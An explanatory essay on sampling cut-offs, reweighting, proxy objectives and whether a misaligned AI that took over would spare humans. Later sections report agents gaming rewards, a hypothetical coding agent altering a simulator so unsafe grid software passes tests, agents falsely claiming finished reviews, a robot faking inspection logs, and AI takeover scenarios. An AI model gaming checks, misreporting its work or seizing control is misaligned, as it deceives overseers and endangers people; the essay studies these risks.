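Later work mostly reconciles the two sides. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six lost 17 to 38 percentage points on a multiple-choice benchmark, mainly because they rambled until they ran out of space or never gave an answer. Every cut-off rule helped the models that collapsed this way. Among the models that kept their accuracy, no rule beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, though the data don't rule out a gain of up to 9 points. Min-p therefore mainly addresses a problem that users of most systems don't encounter, because the default temperature is usually between 0.6 and 1.0.

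Detecting small differences between rules also takes many samples. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that nearly all the rules keep the top part of the same ranked list, so for any two of these rules, one's set contains the other's at each step. They estimate that detecting a one-point difference takes 8 to 32 samples per problem on three common benchmarks and about 210 on a short mathematics competition. New rules still keep appearing. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the cut-off at a sharp drop in the ranked scores, so that changing the temperature doesn't move it.

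Some users can no longer choose a sampling rule. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature, top-p or top-k (which keeps the k most likely tokens) can return an error. OpenRouter (2026), which resells access to models, lists the same parameters as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7.

### What a cut-off loses

People often choose words that a model ranks low. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues checked human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles against five open models. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens would have excluded 18% of the tokens the writers chose, and top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would have excluded about 8%. Content words made up a larger share of the excluded tokens than of the text. Hewitt and colleagues warned that cutting the least likely tokens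 could stop a model from mentioning topics or names that are already rare.

A fixed probability threshold for each token excludes fewer human choices than top-p, which limits the total probability of the tokens kept. In one comparison, top-p excluded 8.8% of human choices while keeping 86 tokens on average, and a threshold of 0.03% per token excluded 4.2% while keeping 91. The threshold keeps more tokens where many continuations are plausible, which is where writers tend to choose unusual words.

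Judging whether a token is noise requires knowing the probabilities of the other tokens as well as its own. A token at 1% may be a sensible choice among a hundred others, or an odd one when another token is nearly certain. More training data can reduce the noise by improving the model's estimates, but log-loss will always leave some probability on every token. Raising the minimum probability would make the problem worse, so the remedy here is a cut-off that depends on context.

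### Large multipliers on rare actions

Noise can also grow when an agent learns from records of actions that it rarely took. Suppose a cleaning robot steams half of the mud stains it meets and one in 1,000 of the ink stains, and its owner wants to know how often steaming would work if the robot used it on every stain. The two kinds of stain are equally common, and steaming removes 90% of mud stains and 10% of ink stains, so the right answer is 50%. But nearly all the stains the robot steamed were mud, so the success rate in its records is about 90%.

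The usual correction is *inverse-probability weighting*, which multiplies each result by 1/p, where p was the probability of taking that action in that situation. A steamed mud stain then counts twice and a steamed ink stain 1,000 times. For an action that always returns r, the weighted result X is r/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so:

E[X] = p × (r/p) = r

Var(X) = p × (r/p)² − r² = r² × (1/p − 1)

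The estimate is correct on average for any p above zero, but its variance grows roughly as 1/p. With r = 1, the variance is 1 for an action taken half the time and 999 for an action taken one time in 1,000. The rarer action therefore needs 999 times as many records for the same precision.

In the robot's case, after 1,000 stains, a single success with ink would raise the estimate by 100 percentage points, from around 45% to an impossible 145%. The variance per stain is 50.7, and nearly all of it comes from ink. The robot would need records of about 20,000 stains to reduce the standard error to 5 percentage points.

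More data remedies this, because a lucky success won't keep recurring as a real effect will. Raising the floor often takes fewer resources. If the robot steamed 1% of ink stains, the multiplier would fall to 100 and the number of records needed to about 2,300, but the robot would run nine more experiments per 1,000 ink stains. An epsilon-greedy agent with ten actions and ε = 0.05 takes every action at least 0.5% of the time, so its multipliers can't exceed 200.

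### Clipping and its bias

An analyst can't raise the minimum probability in existing records, but can *clip* the multiplier by replacing 1/p with a maximum M wherever 1/p is larger than M. The average of X for a clipped action is then p × M × r instead of r, so the estimate is biased towards zero.

If the owner clips the robot's multipliers at 100, the variance per stain falls from 50.7 to 1.2, but the estimate averages 45.5% instead of 50%. The clipped estimate has the smaller expected squared error for up to about 24,000 stains. Beyond that it is worse, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias from clipping.

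Clipping is most harmful when the neglected option is good. If steaming removed every ink stain, the right answer would be 95%, but the clipped estimate would average only 50%. The owner could easily miss that steaming works, which the minimum rate of steaming was supposed to help them discover. It helps to repeat the calculation with several values of M. If the answer changes a lot, it depends on a few rare trials, and the robot should steam more ink stains before anyone relies on the result.

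### Wrong labels among the hardest cases

Some training methods give more weight to the cases a model handles worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so poor results for a small group have little effect on the average. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) minimises the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the examples, within set limits. A common version, called CVaR, uses only the fraction s of examples with the highest losses and gives each of them 1/s times its ordinary weight.

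Examples with wrong labels tend to be among the worst cases, since a good model disagrees with them. If a fraction m of all labels is wrong and those examples have the highest losses, their share of the training objective becomes:

min(m/s, 1)

If 2% of the labels are wrong, the mislabeled examples make up 20% of the objective when s = 10% and all of it when s = 2%.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied DRO to large real datasets where the model would be tested on a subgroup of the population it was trained on. DRO performed relatively poorly and was severely unstable, and they identified outliers as one direct cause. Their method, DORO, discards the examples with the highest losses at each update and applies DRO to the rest. In their experiments, it improved both performance and stability, with CVaR and with a second version of DRO. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*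 (2024) says a smoother robust method needs a similar filter, because its aversion to uncertainty also makes it overemphasise outliers.

A high loss isn't enough to tell why an example is hard. Suppose 1,000 images include 20 with wrong labels and 30 from a rare group that the model doesn't yet recognise, and all 50 have similarly high losses. A filter that drops the 20 images with the highest losses would remove, on average, 8 with wrong labels and 12 from the rare group, which is 40% of the group that DRO was supposed to help.

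*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) finds that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. It attributes these problems to the filter, which is a heuristic. Ranking examples by their current loss is risky in general, because if the model has already started to fit the bad data, the good examples may have the high losses.

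Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help either, because 2% of the labels would still be wrong. A minimum weight on ordinary examples helps somewhat. If half of the objective were the plain average loss, the wrong labels' share of the weight would fall from 20% to 11%. Weighting whole groups by their average loss is more robust, because one wrong label barely changes a large group's average, but someone has to define the groups first.

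A better way to tell rare groups from labelling mistakes is to test whether the examples share a pattern. If the model trains on half of the images from a rare group, it should get better at the other half, whereas random labelling mistakes have no shared pattern to learn. Systematic mistakes do, so they can pass this test, and a second person should independently label a sample of the hardest cases. A cut-off is safest when it removes examples that such a check has shown to be wrong.

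### Keeping a possibility in mind without acting on it

Cutting off the tail of a language model's distribution is compatible with Cromwell's rule, because a zero probability does more harm in prediction than in action. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens incurs an infinite log-loss, while a writer who never uses an unlikely word loses only what that word would have added to the text. Hewitt and colleagues similarly distinguish scoring text, where a model must give even poor text a nonzero probability in order to rank it, from generating text, where the model may do better to produce only good text.

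Holtzman and colleagues encountered this difference when they used an evaluation that combines human judgements with the probabilities behind a text. People preferred the texts that top-p and top-k produced, but both methods scored nearly zero because they give most tokens a probability of zero. When the researchers mixed the original distribution back in with a weight of 10%, top-p scored highest of all the methods.

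*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats choosing the next word as a decision with its own loss function. Always aiming for the most probable text makes sense only if every other text is equally wrong. Similarly, a robot that assigns a 1% chance to a stain being acid has no reason to randomly treat one such stain in a hundred as acid, unless it is experimenting. It should pick the treatment with the highest expected utility and keep the 1% in its beliefs, so that it can update if the floor starts to bubble.

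The cut-off is also temporary if it applies only to the choice. A language model calculates new probabilities at every step, so a word it drops in one sentence may be the most likely choice in the next.

This separation works only if the agent can learn about the option without choosing it. When a model trains on its own truncated samples, the dropped tokens never appear in the data, so training can't reward them. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct for the missing tokens either, because 1/p is undefined when p is zero. A designer might therefore cut off the tail when the model serves users but keep some of it when the model generates training data.

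It also matters whether the agent drops an action or an outcome. The robot can decide never to use a particular cleaning fluid and still take account of the acid. But if it ignores the 1% chance of acid when it calculates the value of mopping, it may mop when it shouldn't, even if it stores that 1% for later.

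## What a small weight in an objective changes

A small weight in an objective matters only if it changes what the agent does, and that depends on what the agent would have to give up to act on it. By contrast, an agent can keep a 1% probability in its beliefs without acting on it and use it later if the evidence changes.

### What happens to attributes the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who relies on a robot to improve the world. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers called attributes, and the person's utility U(s) increases with each one. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where the cost function C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and it gradually changes the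 world until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their Theorem 1 states that if this process converges to a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The paper's main example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. As the system optimised this proxy, true utility rose at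 first, levelled off and then fell. It eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

Suppose the minimum of each attribute is zero and the platform starts with A = 2, B = 4, C = 6 and D = 6, for a total utility of 18. The proxy is highest when A and B are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. True utility is then 14.1, compared with 20 in the best feasible state, where every attribute is 5.

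Theorem 2 describes when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It has two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u.
- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum.

Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers true utility to u or below, and u can be arbitrarily low if the minimum is low enough. The compactness condition typically holds when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses.

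In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the minimum may not be that low. In his example, happiness x and beauty y have a minimum of zero, true utility is x + y, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Maximising happiness alone gives a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each (utility 6) but a gain for one that started with 2 of each (utility 4). Neth adds that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail under those functions too.

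He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible state that minimises it is worse than today's. If the process converges, Theorem 1 then implies that optimising the proxy will end up worse than doing nothing. The platform that starts at 18 meets this condition, because no feasible state with zero diversity has a utility above 17.3. Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a designer, who can ask whether losing an attribute entirely would be worse than the status quo without imagining unlimited losses.

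Language-model agents have no explicit list of attributes, but omissions in their instructions can have a similar effect. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. Among runs that completed the task, agents violated the user's intent in 77.5% when the gap concerned a constraint and 5.6% when it concerned the goal. Across all runs, agents complied with the intended constraints 46.6% of the time when a constraint was ambiguous and 4.7% of the time when it was missing. One could take this difference as a reason to mention everything in an objective, even if only with a small weight.

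### Adding a weight of 0.01

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did not test this remedy, but the result for their recommender follows from a short calculation. If the proxy is A + B + w(C + D) and each attribute has a minimum of zero, the proxy is highest when each attribute is proportional to its weight, because the costs are squares.

| Weight w on C and D | A and B, each | C and D, each | True utility |
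|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.01 | 7.07 | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

A weight of 0.01 recovers only about 2% of the utility lost by omitting diversity and well-being. It recovers even that much only because the first small amount of each uses almost none of the 100 units available. Raising diversity from 0 to 0.07, for example, uses 0.005 units.

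In Neth's example, a weight of 0.01 on beauty would change nothing. When happiness is at its maximum, a small increase in beauty reduces happiness by 1/19 as much, so the agent leaves beauty at zero unless the weight on beauty is above 1/19, or about 5%. With a weight of 0.1, beauty rises to 0.86 and total utility rises from 4.25 to about 5.0.

A positive weight on everything doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to objectives that increase with every attribute people care about but may trade them off wrongly. Optimising such an objective leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that when the feasible states are bounded, any point on the frontier, including the worst, can be optimal for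 some such objective.

In the recommender example, the worst point on the frontier is A = 10 with everything else at zero. Its utility is 10, lower than the 14.1 reached by the proxy that ignored two attributes. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent running a restaurant has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They show only that such objectives exist, and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

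### How returns determine the share

How much a small weight achieves depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose an agent divides a budget of 1 between a main goal and a neglected one. It gives the neglected goal a share x and maximises:

f(1 − x) + w × f(x)

Here f is the value of spending a given amount on a goal, and w is the neglected goal's weight. If the agent spends something on both, the last bit of spending must be worth the same on each, so f′(1 − x) = w × f′(x). For returns whose marginal value at an amount y is proportional to y^(−γ), this gives:

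x / (1 − x) = w^(1/γ)

A higher γ means returns diminish faster. Square-root returns have γ = ½ and logarithmic returns have γ = 1. With linear returns, every unit is worth the same, so the agent spends the whole budget on the goal with the higher weight.

| Returns | Share at w = 0.1 | Share at w = 0.01 | Share at w = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root (γ = ½) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
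| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| −1/y (γ = 2) | 24% | 9% | 1% |

So the same weight of 0.01 can give a neglected goal none of the budget or almost a tenth of it, and a designer can't predict which without knowing the returns.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses the *Inada condition*, under which the marginal value of spending on a goal becomes infinite as the amount spent approaches zero. Every goal with a positive weight therefore gets something. All the returns in the table except linear ones meet this condition. Without it, an agent may abandon a goal entirely.

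Whether the neglected goal receives anything can then depend on the size of the budget. Suppose spending y units on a goal returns ln(1 + y), so that the first unit has a finite value, and the neglected goal's weight is 0.01. An agent with 50 units gives that goal nothing, because even the last unit spent on the main goal is worth more than the first unit spent on the neglected one. Above 99 units, the neglected goal gets a share, which is about 9 units out of 1,000. A growing budget therefore helps a neglected goal if returns on the main goal keep diminishing, but not if they are linear.

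Small weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. Wang and Huang consider an agent whose work has several qualities, only some of which are covered by an evaluation. They assume that the agent behaves as if it gave a covered quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)v and an uncovered one the weight (1 − λ)v, where v is the quality's real importance, r is its reward in the evaluation, and λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose two qualities each have an importance of 1, the evaluation rewards only one of them, at 1, and λ is 0.99. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.01. With logarithmic returns, the uncovered quality gets 1% of the effort when it should get half.

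Wang and Huang prove that such agents never give a quality that isn't covered more effort than the person they work for would want, and generally give it less. Their model builds on a 1991 result by economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

Some goods take a fixed amount of time or resources to secure, and the agent either secures them or doesn't. Suppose a cleaning robot will break a vase unless it spends five minutes covering it, and the owner values the vase as much as 1,000 minutes of cleaning. If the robot gives the owner's valuation a weight of 0.01, the vase counts for 10 minutes and the robot covers it. Below a weight of 0.005, the robot breaks the vase, but any weight above that protects it as well as a weight of 1 would. This is the most favourable case for a small weight, and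 one reason why some people expect that even a tiny concern for humans would keep them alive.

The effect of a small weight depends on how much value the agent could get by doing something else. If putting the cover on took 20 minutes, a weight of 0.01 would no longer save the vase. If returns on cleaning were logarithmic and the shift were ten times longer, the robot would give up only about a tenth as much value by spending five minutes on the cover.

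### Requiring a minimum amount

A designer who knows how much of something is needed can require that amount directly. If the recommender must keep C and D at 1 or more, it sets A and B to 7, and true utility is 16. If the minimum is 4, true utility is 19.7. Weights of about 0.14 and 0.69 would produce the same two results, but only under these conditions. If the resource limit fell from 100 to 25, a system with a weight of 0.14 would reduce C and D from 1 to 0.5, while one with a required minimum of 1 would keep them at 1.

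In some cases, no weight gives a neglected goal the intended share of a budget. If returns are linear, an agent spends nothing on the goal at any weight below 1 and the whole budget on it at any weight above 1. A designer who wants the goal to get 10% has to require that share directly.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty and minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x), no value of c gives that answer. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin(x) is 0 and cos(x) is higher than necessary.

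Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many attempts, because the coefficient sets how heavily a goal counts against the others, not how far the goal is met. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. A systematic search took seven training runs to find an acceptable coefficient, whereas a method that enforces the requirement can meet it in one run.

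One such method treats the weight as a *Lagrange multiplier* and adjusts it during training. The weight rises while the system violates the requirement and falls when the system more than meets it. In the cosine example, this method found the right answer at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tested, as long as they damped the changes in the weight enough.

A stated minimum is also easier to check than a coefficient, because lowering a published minimum is a visible change of policy, while lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues still consider fixed weights suitable for preferences that may be traded off against other aims. They also warn that a system that meets a requirement on its training data may fail it on new data.

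A minimum amount also has drawbacks. The agent has no reason to provide more than the minimum, even when that would take few resources. The designer may also set a minimum that can't be met. In the recommender example, keeping C and D at 8 would take 128 units, but only 100 are available. Enforcing a minimum also requires measuring the attribute, and the designers left community well-being out of the proxy because they could hardly measure it.

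### Leaving unmentioned attributes alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a rule that requires the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so nobody has to set a separate target for each one. The robot's proxy is the person's utility function with those starting values filled in. They state in Proposition 2 that this proxy equals true utility in every state the robot is allowed to enter, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

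On the platform that starts at 18, C and D would stay at 6, and the system could raise A and B to about 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5. That is much better than the 14.3 reached with a weight of 0.01, even though the designers never have to decide how important diversity is relative to other unmentioned attributes. In general, they still need to know how the starting values affect the worth of the attributes they mention, but they don't in this example because utility is a simple sum.

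The rule also preserves whatever was wrong at the start. If C and D had started at 1, they would have stayed there and total utility could not have exceeded 16. A more basic problem is that the robot must avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult, and Neth doubts that anyone can hold constant what they can't measure.

The designers could instead revise the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the cost of that increase. In the recommender, this is 1/(2s), so an attribute at 1 is five times as sensitive as one at 5. They prove that if the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant, the process converges to the best feasible outcome. The proof assumes concave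 utility and convex cost as well as compactness.

Under this scheme, an attribute gains influence as it becomes scarce, whereas a fixed weight of 0.01 stays at 0.01 even when diversity has almost disappeared. But the designers need to be able to measure every attribute at some point, and Neth asks why they would use a proxy at all if they could do that. As a less demanding approach, he suggests stopping the system when things seem to be getting worse and then trying a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving and a system that lets people switch it off.

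### A small reward for the wrong thing

In the cases so far, a small weight has at worst been useless, but it can do serious harm if it rewards a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an agent that moves between three states.

| State | True reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | The agent can stay, or try to reach the means and succeed with a small probability q |
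| Means | −1 | The agent can stay, or move to the goal |
| Goal | M, a large number | The agent returns to the common state |

Suppose q is 0.01 and M is 1,000. An agent that always tries to move on takes an average of 102 steps to complete a cycle and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the designer's objective is correct except that it gives the means a reward of M/20, or 50. Under this objective, completing the cycle earns about 10.3 per step, but staying at the means earns 50 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

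A much smaller reward would have the same effect. The agent stays whenever the reward for the means exceeds M × q/(1 + q), which here is 9.9, or about 1% of the reward for the goal. If q were one in 10,000, about 0.01% would be enough. A reward of zero for the means would also be inaccurate, since the true reward is −1, but the agent would still go on to the goal.

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers objectives that mix the true reward r of each state with its value V, which measures the future reward the agent can expect from there. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the goal comes next. Up to a change of scale, the mixed objective is:

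(1 − β) × r + β × V

For any fixed β above zero, the agent gets stuck at the means if M is large enough and q is small enough. Having q below β/3 and M above 9/β² is sufficient. For a β of 1%, this means q below 1 in 300 and M above 90,000. With the figures in the example, the agent gets stuck when β is above about 1.1%.

The theorem applies only to this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues identify two features that could cause the same problem elsewhere: the agent can't return to the goal often, and it can return any number of times to a state that leads towards the goal but has little reward of its own.

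Learning from human choices can add such a term to an AI's objective. People who compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends closer to success. A common method of learning rewards treats this preference as a preference for the final state itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward can equal V up to a constant, which corresponds to β = 1. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

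An agent trained with learned rewards on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Designers have made the same mistake when writing rewards by hand. An agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a destination learned to circle the destination, and another, rewarded for hitting targets along a boat-race course, drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly.

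Rewarding progress can still be useful, because an agent learns slowly if it gets a reward only at the end. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a safer way to do this, now known as potential-based shaping. In its simplest form, the designer gives each state a progress score and rewards the agent for the change in that score. Riding towards the destination earns points and riding back loses them, so a full circle earns nothing. Standing on the top rung also earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to stay there.

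### Cheap imitations

A term in an objective can also fail because the agent finds a quicker way to satisfy it than the designer intended. Suppose a cleaning robot's objective includes inspecting the fire exits, measured by entries in a log. An inspection takes five minutes and a false entry takes six seconds. If the term's weight is so small that an entry is worth one minute of cleaning, a real inspection is a net loss of four minutes, while a false entry is a net gain of 0.9 minutes. The robot therefore fills the log with false entries and never visits the exits.

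Raising the weight isn't enough. If an entry were worth 10 minutes, a real inspection would be profitable, but a false entry would still earn more. Suppose the owner checks some entries and gives no credit for false ones. A real inspection then pays better than a false entry if:

(chance of detection) × (value of an entry) > 4.9 minutes

If an entry were worth 10 minutes, the owner would have to detect about half of the false ones. If it were worth 100 minutes, detecting 5% would be enough. If it were worth one minute, even perfect detection would not produce an inspection, because the robot would do better by skipping it. A smaller weight therefore makes honest work harder to encourage, and checking helps only if the weight is also large enough to make up for the time the work takes.

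Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards having fewer power outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. It scores well on both terms, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has increased. A designer could add a term to rule out either trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

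Current agents often report work they haven't done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that when agents left a review incomplete, they explicitly claimed to have completed it in 52.8% of cases and failed to disclose the gap in another 27.5%. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents increased how much of the material they covered, but they still claimed to have finished 50.3% of the reviews they left incomplete. One possible cause is training in which evaluators reward a convincing summary without checking the work behind it, though the study did not test this.

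Limiting how hard an agent optimises may help where adding terms doesn't. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a proxy containing very little information about people's preferences can still improve on the situation without AI if a suitable limit keeps the agent close to safe default behaviour. Cross and colleagues recommend studying *quantilisers*, which choose at random from a top fraction of actions, such as the best 10%, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. But if false log entries are among the best 10%, a quantiliser may still choose one. The limit also makes the agent less likely to find an unusually good plan.

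## Whether a tiny concern for humans would keep people alive

A cleaning robot that gives a vase 1% of its true value will still cover it if that takes only five minutes. Some AI safety researchers make a similar argument about what would happen to people if a *misaligned* AI, one with goals its developers never intended, took control of the world:

1. The AI might still care slightly about the people who are alive.
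2. Sparing them would cost it only a minute share of its resources.
3. An AI that cares slightly about something will give up a minute share of its resources for it.
4. Nothing else would give it a stronger reason to kill people.
5. Therefore it would probably let people live.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended much of this argument in online exchanges with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI with no interest in people would destroy them. It could burn plants and animals for energy, and if it enclosed the Sun to capture all the light, Earth would freeze. It would also have reason to stop people from building a rival AI. Soares didn't argue at length that an AI would be so indifferent, but he thought that making one care even a tiny bit was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

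Christiano replied that the disagreement depended mainly on this point. If an AI gives up almost nothing by sparing people, even a tiny preference for or against them will matter more to it than the resources it could gain. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

Neither of them would find a takeover acceptable just because people survived it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), which also expects slight concern to save people, describes the result as a permanent loss. People might live well, but on a tiny fraction of the resources humanity could otherwise have had.

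### What sparing people would cost

An AI that industrialised Earth as fast as possible would make the planet uninhabitable, so it would have to slow down to keep people alive. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. The AI would lose some resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving out of reach. He estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone.

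Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Keeping people physically alive, perhaps in shelters while the oceans boil, would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Preserving Earth's environment would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them on computers, as *uploads*, might take about a trillionth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth is about four galaxies.

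A small cost doesn't give an AI a reason to pay it. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, was answering people who expect an AI to leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers only a tiny part of the sky. With r for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun, its share of the Sun's light is:

r² / (4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

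An AI that enclosed the Sun but left a hole for Earth would therefore lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to hand it over. Even if he spent his money on random things at $77 each, he would run out after about two billion purchases, and there are far more things than that he could buy.

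Some people hope that trade would give AI systems a reason to keep humans alive. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that the law doesn't imply that trading with someone is more profitable than taking their land. Horses could still do useful work after the invention of the car, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

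Yudkowsky limits his conclusion to an AI that doesn't care about people. If it did care, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, because human bodies use so little energy. Each runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The sunlight argument therefore refutes the claim that an AI would spare people just because doing so takes few resources. It doesn't refute Christiano's argument, because he also expects the AI to have some concern for people.

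### Why an AI might care slightly

Christiano defines kindness as caring whether existing weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans collectively would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on this. He thinks they would also spend more than a trillionth, which he puts at about $100 a year for all of humanity, on a wide range of other goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Humans are the only example so far of minds this intelligent, so he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

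He also argues that kindness is more likely in a mind with many different preferences. If an AI's preferences consist of 1,000 equally weighted strands, each with a 0.1% chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 63%. A single strand would be a thousandth of the total, far more than people need. The 63% figure holds only if the strands are independent. If one training process shaped them all, they could all lack kindness for the same reason, and the chance could be much closer to 0.1%.

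Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness depended on peculiarities of human history, such as people's need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano answers that a long list of such causes makes kindness less surprising, since other minds will have peculiarities of their own. Developers train AI systems to imitate humans and to seem kind, and he sees no reason to think this is a worse source of kindness than evolution was.

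Christiano takes seriously one difference between humans and AI systems: evolution shaped human motives before humans were clever enough to notice when kindness put them at a disadvantage, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. If kindness lowered an AI's score during training, enough training would remove it. Christiano doubts that this applies to kindness too slight to affect the score. His argument is a good reason not to be nearly certain that an AI would have no concern for humans at all, but one kind species is a weak basis for a precise probability.

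### Does slight caring buy a slight share?

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes questioned whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a slight share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. If the two cost the same, they buy only peaches, as in the earlier case of linear returns. The commenter concluded that a small preference for saving Earth would matter only if the AI's other goals had steeply diminishing returns or it had a strong desire for variety. Even a billionth of the universe may be a galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for something it likes better.

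Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither. He uses "slight caring" to mean being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that share could buy. He would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare people. But he thinks even fairly utilitarian humans wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, so this kind of caring seems natural to him.

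His definition makes the third premise true but the first one harder to establish, because the AI's care must now grow with its wealth. The commenter thought this was a good description of some humans and of groups of agents that bargain with one another, but not of a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning.

Another reader sketched an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion units, as much as it gains from 8 million stars. The reader expected such an AI to slow its expansion to save people. But if the delay meant losing one galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the AI would lose 100 trillion units by waiting, about 12,500 times what it would lose by killing everyone. It would spare people only if it had to give up less than about one part in 50 trillion of the reachable universe to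 do so. The same concern for people would easily save them from an AI confined to the Solar System.

An AI that says it would rather save people might also fail to do so if the plan is long. The commenter with the peaches noted that each step gives the AI another chance to switch to an option it likes better. If it had a 99% chance of staying with the plan at each of 1,000 steps, it would complete the plan about once in 23,000 attempts.

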